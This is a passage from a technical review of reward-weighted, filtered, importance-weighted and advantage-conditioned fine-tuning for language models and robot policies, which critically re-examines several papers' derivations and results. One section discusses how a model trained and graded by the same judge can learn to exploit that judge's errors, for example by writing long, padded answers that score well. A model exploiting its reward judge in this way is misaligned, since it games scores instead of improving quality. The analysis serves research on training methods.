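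Sharpening the weights can't correct a wrong ranking. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) analyses how a simplified softmax policy updates on groups of answers scored by a critic. If the best answer's advantage is no higher than a worse answer's, the update doesn't favour the best answer over the worse one and may do the opposite. The paper's method raises standardised scores to a power, which widens gaps that are already informative but keeps the scores in the same order. Changing the temperature also preserves the order.

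### One judge for both weighting and grading

If the same judge sets the weights and grades the results, a model that has learned the judge's mistakes scores higher for repeating them. The table shows what set the weights and what graded the results in each experiment.

| Experiment | Set the weights | Graded the result |
|---|---|---|
| DAR, main comparison | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4-Turbo |
| DAR, ablations | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-72B |
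| DAR, MT-Bench | Reward model | GPT-4 |
| VAR, reward tables and GRPO comparison | OffsetBiasRM | OffsetBiasRM |
| VAR, win rates | OffsetBiasRM | GPT-4o |
| VAR, benchmarks | OffsetBiasRM | Correct answers and program tests |
| Distillation | Rules | Correct answers |

OffsetBiasRM is a reward model trained to avoid common biases, including a preference for length. An example from Du and colleagues suggests that this training didn't entirely succeed. Asked how to find out how much petrol a car holds, the VAR model recommended checking the owner's manual or asking the manufacturer, and its answer received a score of 31.7. A DPO model gave a long answer with digressions on storage limits for gas fuels and restrictions during pollution season, which received 60.8. Even at β = 10, exponential weights would give the long answer 18 times the weight of the short one.

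VAR avoided such answers partly because it trained on a fixed dataset that presumably contained few of them. A model that samples its own answers and revisions could eventually produce one, and training would then give it a high weight. Du and colleagues had already found that scoring errors badly hurt the method. They decided against training on the dataset that matched their test because its reward models often scored the answer people had rejected above the one people had chosen.

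GPT-4o's verdicts are stronger evidence for VAR's results. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model, VAR's answers beat the human-preferred answers in the dataset 71% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO's. But DPO did better on the harmlessness prompts with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which won 76% of comparisons after DPO and 63% after VAR.

A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Qwen2-72B's marks have a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-4's, according to He and colleagues. If quality and errors are normally distributed, as in the worked example, and both judges' scores have the same spread, exponential weighting on Qwen2-72B's marks raises GPT-4's average mark 80% as much as it raises Qwen2-72B's own.

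Under that model, Qwen2-72B's agreement with people on about 75% of pairs means that half of any gain in its scores is real. For each point of true improvement, Qwen2-72B's scores would rise by 2 points and GPT-4's by 1.6, so switching to GPT-4 as the grader removes less than half of the exaggeration. People's choices are noisy, so the real share of the gain may well be higher than half, but errors shared by the two judges would still inflate the result.

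The DAR ablations are more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because Qwen2-72B both set the weights and graded the results. A temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20 scored best, and the main comparison used the same settings. A setting that led the trained model to exploit Qwen2-72B's mistakes more would also have scored higher.

Tests with known answers avoid the problem, and VAR's results on them were mixed. VAR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 61.8 to 68.4, while DPO lowered it to 57.4. But VAR also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86.1% to 74.3%, a loss that could easily fail to show up in a reward model's scores for conversations.

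## Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on expected reward

The exponential weights in DAR and VAR come from a limit on KL divergence. Threshold filtering and linear reward weighting instead come from applying a single inequality to the expected reward. This derivation shows that they are the same method applied to different scores.

### From expected reward to a weighted loss

Let r(y) be the reward for an answer y to some prompt. The expected reward J of a new policy π is an average over answers that π writes, but the developer only has answers from the sampling policy μ. Weighting each of those by the ratio of its two probabilities gives the same average:

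$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

This holds as long as μ can write everything that π can. The ratio is hard to work with, because for an answer of 300 tokens it is a product of 300 factors and can easily be enormous or almost zero. For any positive number u, however, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio gives

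$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log\pi(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on π, and the other term is the objective of linear reward weighting. The bound requires nonnegative rewards, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

Roboticists have known the bound since the 2000s. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies it to filtered data. If r is 1 for answers above a cutoff and 0 for the rest, the expected reward J is the probability that the model's answer is above the cutoff, and the objective is the log-likelihood of the accepted answers, as in threshold filtering. Reward-weighted regression uses the same formula with exp(s/β) as the reward, so it bounds the average of exp(s/β), which a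 few very high scores can dominate.

The two sides are equal when π equals μ, so a policy that does better than μ on the bound also has a higher expected reward than μ. This guarantee applies to the judge's scores rather than true quality, and μ is whatever process wrote the samples.

The bound can be very loose away from μ. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, where the left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls and the right lever does so on every pull. The sampling policy pulls each equally often. Filtering keeps twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so the trained policy pulls the right lever two thirds of the time.

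| Chance of pulling the right lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (sampling policy) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67% (after filtering) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −∞ |

The bound includes the logarithm of the policy's probability for each action that earned a reward, so it falls to minus infinity if any of those probabilities is zero. The best policy therefore has the worst possible bound, because it never takes rewarded actions that are worse than the best one. For the same reason, weighting linearly by reward makes mediocre answers less likely, but even a perfect fit still gives them some probability.

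This matters less for filtering than the example suggests. The left lever stays in the filtered data because the same action sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a model that fits the filtered data perfectly writes only accepted answers. Its expected reward is then 1, so a tighter bound couldn't improve it.

### Tightening the bound with importance weights

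Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted fine-tuning introduces a third policy q, which the developer is free to choose. Writing π/μ as (q/μ)·(π/q) and applying the inequality only to the second factor gives the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The bound is tight when π equals q, so q should follow the model during training. In practice, q is a slightly outdated copy of the model that the algorithm refreshes periodically. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of accepted answers and multiplies the loss on each answer by the ratio of its probability under q to its probability under μ.

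In the lever example, each complete refit doubles the odds of pulling the right lever. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, then to 4:1, and after five refits the policy pulls the right lever 97% of the time. Five rounds of sampling and filtering would have the same effect, but refitting needs no new samples. Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. That information comes from knowing the sampling policy μ, which tried both levers equally often. Since left pulls are half as common as right pulls among the successes, the left lever must fail more often.

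With few samples, the same procedure can favour answers because they are rare. Suppose μ had a 10% chance of writing one accepted answer and a 1% chance of writing another, and the dataset happens to contain each once. Plain fine-tuning gives each a probability of 50%. Dividing by their probabilities under μ gives ratios of 5 and 50, so the next refit gives the rarer answer 91% of the probability, and the one after gives it 99%. In a large sample the rarer answer would appear a tenth as often, which would cancel the effect, but a fine-tuning set rarely contains the same long answer twice. The ratio also contains no information from the judge, so a wrongly accepted answer can gain weight as easily as a good one.

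Qin and Springenberg limit the weights in two ways. One clips the ratio to a fixed range, first for each token and then for the whole answer. The other multiplies the logarithm of each token's ratio by a constant k before summing the logarithms, so a small k brings every weight close to 1.

For their language model they combine the two, but the published formula leaves it unclear how much the weights varied. Taken literally, it adds between 0.02 and 0.18 to the logarithm of an answer's weight for every token, so at the start of training an answer would have e²⁰ times the weight of one 1,000 tokens shorter. If the code averages over tokens instead, all the weights lie between 1.02 and 1.20, which is almost plain fine-tuning. The code may also compute the weights in some other way.

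### Counting the cutoffs an answer clears

For graded scores, Qin and Springenberg set several cutoffs and make the reward the number of cutoffs an answer clears. An answer that clears three cutoffs counts three times in the training data. They call this SFT(Q), which amounts to linear weighting with the score rounded to a few levels.

The steps limit the influence of outliers. In the eight-revision example, cutoffs at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 give the bad revision a third of the weight, because its score of 4.0 counts no more than another revision's accurate 0.9. The average deserved score is 0.10, close to the 0.15 from a single cutoff at 0. Linear weights, with 1.2 added to every score so that none is negative, give the bad revision 40% of the weight and an average deserved score of −0.21, the same as plain fine-tuning. If that revision deserved its 4.0, the average would be 1.77 with the three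 cutoffs and 1.40 with the single one.

Qin and Springenberg also state that SFT(Q) has a tighter bound than filtering, but they don't prove it. SFT(Q) bounds the expected number of cutoffs cleared, while filtering bounds the probability of clearing the first one, so comparing the bounds gives little evidence about which objective produces the better policy.

### Reasoning and control results

The reasoning experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which other researchers had selected from 59,000 candidates. All 1,000 solutions counted as good, so the experiment tested importance weights without graded scores. Another model had written the solutions, and its probabilities weren't available, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model in place of μ. The weights therefore measured how much training had raised a solution's probability, which is not the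 ratio in the derivation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Importance weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| Importance weights per solution | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain there is three problems. The plain fine-tuning results come from the earlier project, and there are no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

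Other groups have had less success with the method. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), importance-weighted fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 5.13% on MATH-500, below the 8.65% from plain fine-tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the method trained similarly to the paper's own method but performed worse in the end. Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors had less reason to tune this one.

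In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) study a related method called dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each example by the model's current probability of it. They prove that its lower bound on expected reward is tighter than that of plain fine-tuning whenever those probabilities differ. But examples that are already likely get more weight and become likelier still, while the effective sample size shrinks. Llama 2 7B had an average accuracy of 31.4% before training. Training on 10,000 medical questions brought it to 33.4% with plain fine-tuning and 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model raised dynamic fine-tuning's accuracy to 42.0% but lowered plain fine-tuning's to 31.0%. With 100,000 questions, dynamic fine-tuning beat plain fine-tuning even without the penalty, so the instability depends on the data.

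Qin and Springenberg's control experiments have graded scores. They first trained a policy to imitate all the recorded episodes, then fine-tuned it on the top 10% by total reward. For SFT(Q), the cutoffs were the top 10%, 5% and 2%. On the kitchen task, they fine-tuned on the top 5% of a set of successful episodes. The table gives means and standard deviations across training runs.

| Task | Filtering | SFT(Q) | SFT(Q) with importance weights |
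|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed data | 35.1 ± 4.4 | 39.3 ± 4.2 | 40.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hopper, mixed data | 79.0 ± 6.1 | 84.9 ± 2.9 | 85.0 ± 4.1 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 58.8 ± 7.3 | 66.2 ± 5.5 | 75.8 ± 2.4 |
| Same three, expert data (average) | 104.2 | 103.6 | 104.2 |
| Small ant maze | 59.7 ± 9.1 | 60.7 ± 8.6 | 63.1 ± 10.5 |
| Kitchen | 45.6 ± 8.5 | 58.2 ± 6.2 | 61.8 ± 4.1 |

Graded weights helped on mixed data and made no difference on expert data, where the top episodes are probably similar. This pattern makes sense, although most of the gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The expert results contradict the paper's claim that SFT(Q) clearly outperforms filtering on all tasks.

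Importance weights gave their largest gain on Walker2d, where the settings were very different from those for the other tasks, including a k ten times as large and fewer than half as many training steps. SFT(Q) used one set of settings on nearly every task, so some of that gain may come from tuning. On the kitchen task, imitating all the successful episodes scored 62.5, so weighting only made up for the episodes the filter had discarded.

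### Linear weights on conversations

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same bound and uses a language model's scores as the reward. The results below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct tries to solve each problem over three turns. A scripted user asks for a solution, then encourages the model to think harder, and finally asks for its answer. The model has three of these conversations per problem, at different sampling temperatures. GPT-4o gives each conversation an overall score from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give the reward. The user's words contribute only a constant to the bound, because training doesn't change how likely they are. Every turn by the model gets the weight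 of the whole conversation, so a poor first attempt that leads to a good final answer gets the same weight as the answer.

This method is called ReFit. A variant, SWiFt, standardises each reward by subtracting the mean reward of the three conversations and dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. About half the weights are negative, so the objective is no longer a lower bound, and the model learns to avoid the worse conversations. With only three conversations, no standardised reward can exceed 1.15. As with softmax weights on standardised scores, a small lead in reward counts as much as a large one.

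The comparison includes STaR-GATE, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring conversations; a version of STaR-GATE with an added distillation step; and two forms of DPO. One applies DPO to final answers without a conversation, and the other (StepDPO) applies it at each turn. The table averages the published results over six datasets, which cover science and general-knowledge questions, database queries and mathematics tutoring. In "thinking" mode, the model is prompted to write its reasoning between tags.

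| Method | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, standard | GPT-4o's mark, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 34.6% | 5.50 |
| STaR-GATE (filtering) | 57.3% | 64.1% | 5.47 |
| STaR-GATE with distillation | 58.6% | 55.4% | 4.52 |
| DPO | 56.0% | 49.1% | 4.58 |
| StepDPO | 56.3% | 48.6% | 4.59 |
| ReFit (linear weights) | 63.4% | 64.2% | 5.58 |
| SWiFt (standardised weights) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 5.55 |

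Mukherjee and colleagues report that ReFit makes major gains over fine-tuning and DPO, and argue that both lose information by treating the reward as a threshold. The gap to DPO is large, although both forms of DPO beat ReFit on the tutoring dataset. DPO also mostly stopped using the reasoning tags; on one dataset its rate of use was 7.1%, compared with 98.1% for ReFit. ReFit beat filtering by 6 points in thinking mode but only matched it in standard mode. If the lost information were the main problem with filtering, one would expect ReFit to lead in both modes.

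The last column is more troubling, because the weights were supposed to raise GPT-4o's mark. ReFit more than doubled accuracy but raised the mark by only 0.08. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy in thinking mode rose from 27.7% to 71.0%, while GPT-4o's separate mark for choosing the correct answer fell from 6.57 to 6.43. The accuracy measure requires the final answer to match the reference, so the starting model probably gave many correct answers in a form that didn't match. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from learning the expected form, which almost any fine-tuning would teach.

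The linear weights were probably also quite even. They reduce the effective sample size to a fraction 1/(1 + variance/mean²) of the data and raise the average score by variance/mean. If the scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the effective sample size is 90% of the data and the weighted average is only 0.67 points higher than the plain average. ReFit may therefore be close to imitating every conversation equally. Its advantage over filtering in thinking mode could come from keeping all the conversations rather than from weighting them. The comparison doesn't include an unweighted run, which would have tested this.

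### Random weights as a control

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, ran a control of this kind, but they weight prompts by how often the model currently fails on them, rather than using a judge to weight responses by quality. Each prompt comes with one expert solution. During training, the model attempts the problem a few times, a program checks the attempts, and the expert solution gets a weight of 1 minus the success rate, so one success in four attempts gives a weight of 0.75.

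One control replaces these weights with random ones that have the same average. If the gain came only from smaller updates, as with a lower learning rate, random weights would produce it too. A second control uses a threshold, dropping a prompt if all four attempts succeed and otherwise giving it full weight. The table shows results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The AIME results are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

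| Weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain fine-tuning) | 0.0 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 15.7 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 15.2 |
| Threshold | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.8 | 15.2 |
| 1 minus success rate | 6.7 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 |

Random weights didn't reproduce the gains, which is some evidence that it matters which prompts get the weight. But the gains themselves are doubtful for this model. The difference in each AIME column amounts to three problems or fewer, and MATH-500 shows no gain over equal weights. On GPQA Diamond, guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the improvement from 15.7% to 20.7% may again reflect the form of the answer. The method looks better on a 4-billion-parameter model, where it scored 79.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.4% for plain fine-tuning. However, Wen and colleagues ran the controls only on the smallest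 model.

The threshold was also very lenient. A model that solves a problem half the time succeeds on all four attempts only 6% of the time, so the filter would have dropped few prompts, and its results on the two larger tests are close to those of equal weights. A stricter threshold might have done better.

The random weights matched the average of the real ones but not necessarily their spread. For answers scored by a judge, a developer could match both by calculating the weights as usual and then shuffling them among the answers to each prompt. Shuffling keeps the effective sample size and the total weight of every prompt the same, so any difference in performance would have to come from the judge's ranking.

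## Conditioning against weighting in robot training

Korbak and colleagues compared conditioning with AWR on internet text, so their results don't show which method works better on a model's own attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that with laundry-folding robots. They used the same recordings, many of them made by earlier versions of the policy, to train a robot policy with conditioning, with AWR and with PPO. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of the robot's arms.

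### How RECAP labels its data

RECAP, the conditioning method, starts from recorded attempts at a task: demonstrations by people operating the arms, the robot's own attempts, and attempts in which a person took over to correct a mistake. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict how many time steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that will fail.

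The advantage of an action comes from two predictions 50 steps apart. Suppose that before the robot folds a sleeve, the value function predicts 2,000 more steps to finish the task, and afterwards it predicts 1,930. The robot got 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the sleeve slips and the second prediction is 1,990, the advantage is −40.

A threshold turns the advantage into a phrase, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which appears in the policy's input just before the actions. The policy trains on all the recordings, and at run time the input always contains the positive phrase. The good and bad tokens in language models work the same way. Actions by a person correcting the robot always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts.

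Amin and colleagues set the threshold by percentile, so that about 40% of the robot's attempts usually count as positive during fine-tuning. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the positive share to about 10% of the data, because the policy learned from demonstrations was reliable but slow.

### Strengthening the label

RECAP omits the label from a random 30% of training examples, so the policy learns to act both with and without it. A technique called guidance can then exaggerate the difference between the two. If a is an action, o is what the robot observes and + is the positive label, guidance of strength g gives

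$$\pi_g(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,+)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right)^{g}$$

At g = 1 this is the ordinary conditioned policy. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that action a gets a positive label, so

$$\pi_g(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\,P(+\mid o,a)^g=\pi(a\mid o)\,e^{\,g\log P(+\mid o,a)}$$

This has the same form as AWR's target policy, with log P(+) as the score and 1/g as the temperature. Unlike a raw score, log P(+) can't exceed zero, so an extremely high advantage counts no more than one that is reliably above the threshold.

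The table works this out for three invented ways of grasping a shirt.

| | Grasp A | Grasp B | Grasp C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recordings | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a positive label | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Policy at g = 1 | 47.4% | 39.5% | 13.2% |
| Policy at g = 2 | 66.9% | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Policy at g = 8 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Guidance has an effect here only because the same grasp is sometimes labelled positive and sometimes negative. If each action always got the same label, its probability of a positive label would be 0 or 1, and raising that to a power would change nothing. Guidance therefore favours actions with consistently positive labels. This helps against random labelling errors, but a grasp that the value function overrates every time has a probability of 1 and gains as much as a good one.

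Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance can push actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and make the robot's movements too aggressive. They set the guidance strength g to 1 by default, raise it to between 1.5 and 2.5 where that helps, and rely mainly on the threshold.

### The laundry comparison

In the comparison task, the robot takes a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flattens it, folds it and stacks it within 200 seconds. Throughput, the number of successful folds per hour, depends on both reliability and speed. RECAP ran for two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and its throughput finished 50% above its starting level.

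AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower, so its throughput fell far short of RECAP's. PPO also fell far short, partly because it was stable only with very small updates. Both methods struggled to improve on the policy from which RECAP started its two rounds, even though they trained on the same data as the final RECAP model, including some collected by an already improved policy.

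Other differences favoured RECAP. AWR started from a model pretrained by plain imitation, while RECAP's starting model had already been trained with advantage labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The researchers adjusted RECAP's threshold for speed on this task, but they don't report AWR's temperature or its cap on the weights. The starting policy already succeeded most of the time, so the task mainly measures how well each method speeds up a reliable robot. The result is good evidence that RECAP as a whole beat one version of AWR at that, but weak evidence about conditioning and weighting in general.

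The PPO result applies even less well to language models, because PPO needs the probability of each action, and the robot's action network can only approximate it.

### Does weighting throw data away?

Amin and colleagues argue that AWR discards or heavily down-weights much of the data and so amounts to filtered imitation, while conditioning learns from all of it. How strongly AWR down-weights data depends on its temperature, which can make the weights nearly equal or as selective as a strict filter.

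The slowness of the AWR policy also fits this explanation poorly. If AWR had trained almost entirely on the actions with the highest advantages, it would have learned mostly from fast folding, and the shortage of data would probably have hurt reliability more than speed. A reliable but slow policy looks more like the result of overly even weights that let the slow demonstrations dominate.

A policy conditioned on the positive label also imitates only the 10% of the data with that label. The rest can help only indirectly, for instance by teaching the network to recognise a collar or predict how cloth moves.

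*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared conditioning with a filter that used the same labels. Each policy made 50 attempts at opening a wardrobe door with a robot. The times cover only successful attempts.

| Training | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings | 34% | 51.7 s |
| Filtering by a classifier's labels | 76% | 50.5 s |
| Conditioning on the same labels | 86% | 43.2 s |
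| Conditioning on labels from a value function | 64% | 42.5 s |

The filter removed only 5.7% of the frames, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why it did worse than conditioning. The gap was five attempts out of 50 and may be due to chance. The source of the labels made a bigger difference, and conditioning on the worse labels did worse than filtering by the better ones. Both conditioned policies were faster than the filtered one, as in the laundry experiment, although each policy's average time covers a different set of successful attempts.

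*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that bad recordings need a label if they stay in the training data. A policy trained to fold towels on a mixture of successes, failures and recoveries succeeded in 70% of attempts when its input included a value between 0 and 1. It succeeded in only 20% without the value, given the same data, starting point and training budget. A policy trained on successes alone succeeded in 40%. Each percentage comes from only about ten attempts, but the gap is large.

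A graded value did not clearly beat RECAP's binary label. When Liufu and colleagues reproduced the offline part of RECAP with a matched amount of recovery data, the binary label averaged 75% on two tasks and the graded value 70%. When a person disturbed the robot during the task, the binary label scored 60% and the graded value 65%. Wang and colleagues found that, with the label in the prompt, going from two labels to three lowered success from 70% to 67% at stacking bowls and from 40% to 20% at hanging a key. But their finer labels divided up the same rough measure of progress, so the result is weak evidence about how a well-calibrated score would perform.

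### What a wrong score does

With exponential weights, one overrated example can dominate training. In the eight-revision example, the bad revision received 87% of the weight at β = 1. Under conditioning, a scoring error matters only if it moves an example across the threshold, and that example then counts as one mislabelled example. If every revision scoring above 0 were labelled positive, the bad revision would be one of four positive examples. A model that fitted the data perfectly would write it 25% of the time when asked for a positive answer, which is also its share under the filter.

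That protection depends on a lenient threshold. With a cutoff of 0.8, the bad revision is one of two positive examples. It is the only positive example if just the top eighth of the revisions count as positive, which is close to the 10% in the laundry experiment. Conditioning uses the cutoff to label the data instead of selecting it, but with a strict cutoff, the only positive examples are still the revisions the judge scored highest.

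When the judge underrates a good example, a filter discards it, while conditioning teaches the model to associate it with the negative label. Guidance makes this worse. If two actions are equally good and equally common in the data, but one gets a positive label 90% of the time and the other 60%, the policy prefers the first by 1.5 to 1 at guidance strength g = 1 and by 26 to 1 at g = 8.

Most wrong labels occur near the threshold. If the judge's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an example whose true score is 0.2 below the threshold gets a positive label 42% of the time, compared with 2% for one that is 2 below. RECAP's advantages are particularly prone to these errors because each is the difference between two predictions. If the two predictions have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their difference has twice that variance.

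Wang and colleagues therefore replace the value function with a classifier that predicts the label directly from two frames. They train it on clean demonstrations to predict whether the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. Applied to frames 50 apart, it gives a negative label when the robot seems to have made too little progress. On bowl stacking, it identified 79% of the good frames, against 71% for a thresholded value function, and about 98% of each method's positive labels were correct. The policy trained on the classifier's labels succeeded in 70% of 30 attempts, and the policy trained on the value function's labels succeeded in 50% of 30.

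Part of the classifier's advantage could come from a better-placed cutoff, so noise in the value function may not be the main reason for this difference. The value-function baseline labelled the top 70% of frames positive, but the recordings contained few bad frames. If 95% of frames are good, a 70% quota allows at most 74% of them to be labelled positive, however accurate the ranking. The classifier had no quota and labelled only about 5% of the training frames negative. The success rates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 52–83% and 33–67%.

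A correct label helps only if it affects the policy's actions. In these models, a label in the prompt passes through the language part of the network before it reaches the part that generates movements. When Wang and colleagues instead fed the classifier's label into every layer of the action network, success rose from 70% to 90% on bowl stacking and from 40% to 57% on key hanging. Liufu and colleagues measured the label's effect by conditioning the same towel-folding policy on different values. It succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with the highest value and 14 of 30 with the lowest, so the label only partly controlled its behavior.

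### Both methods in one system

Weighting and conditioning can be combined. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a system that used both in the LeHome Challenge 2026, a garment-folding competition for two-armed robots. The system came first of 62 teams in the simulated round, with a 79.63% success rate, and second in the final on real robots.

The system applies AWR by sampling frames for training batches with probability proportional to exp(A), where A is the standardised advantage, clipped to between −2 and 2. On average this has the same effect as multiplying the loss by the weight, but it avoids spending computation on frames that would barely count. If the advantages were roughly normal, the effective sample size was 49% of the data and no frame had more than 4.7 times the average weight, so weighting at this temperature is far from discarding most of the data.

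The label, which marks a frame as a good example, is a softened version of RECAP's. Frames with a negative advantage never get it. For other frames, the probability of getting it rises from 50% at an advantage of 0 to 90% at an advantage of 2.

Larchenko tuned the guidance strength during data collection, starting with values between 0 and 2. The highest value kept working best, and he ended up at 7 to 9, far above the range that Amin and colleagues recommend. High values may have worked best because the weighted sampling had already shifted the unlabelled policy towards good actions, which left a smaller difference for guidance to amplify.

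Both methods use the same advantage, so neither corrects the other's errors. If the system gives a frame an advantage of 1 when it should be −1, the frame enters training 7.4 times as often as it should and also carries the positive label 70% of the time. To reduce errors in the advantage itself, Larchenko subtracts only half of the predicted value as the baseline, because the prediction is noisy. If the prediction is the true value plus an independent error, the best fraction to subtract is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the prediction. The same kind of ratio gave the share of a score gain that was real in the worked example. Larchenko later estimated from the recordings that the best fraction was between about 0.4 and 0.8.

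The system also varied the simulated scenes heavily, replayed rare successes and chose the best of two or three candidate movements at run time. Larchenko calls the report an engineering case study with little formal ablation, and says he can't tell which parts were necessary. The ranking shows that weighting and conditioning can work together in a very strong system, but a version with only one of them might also have won.
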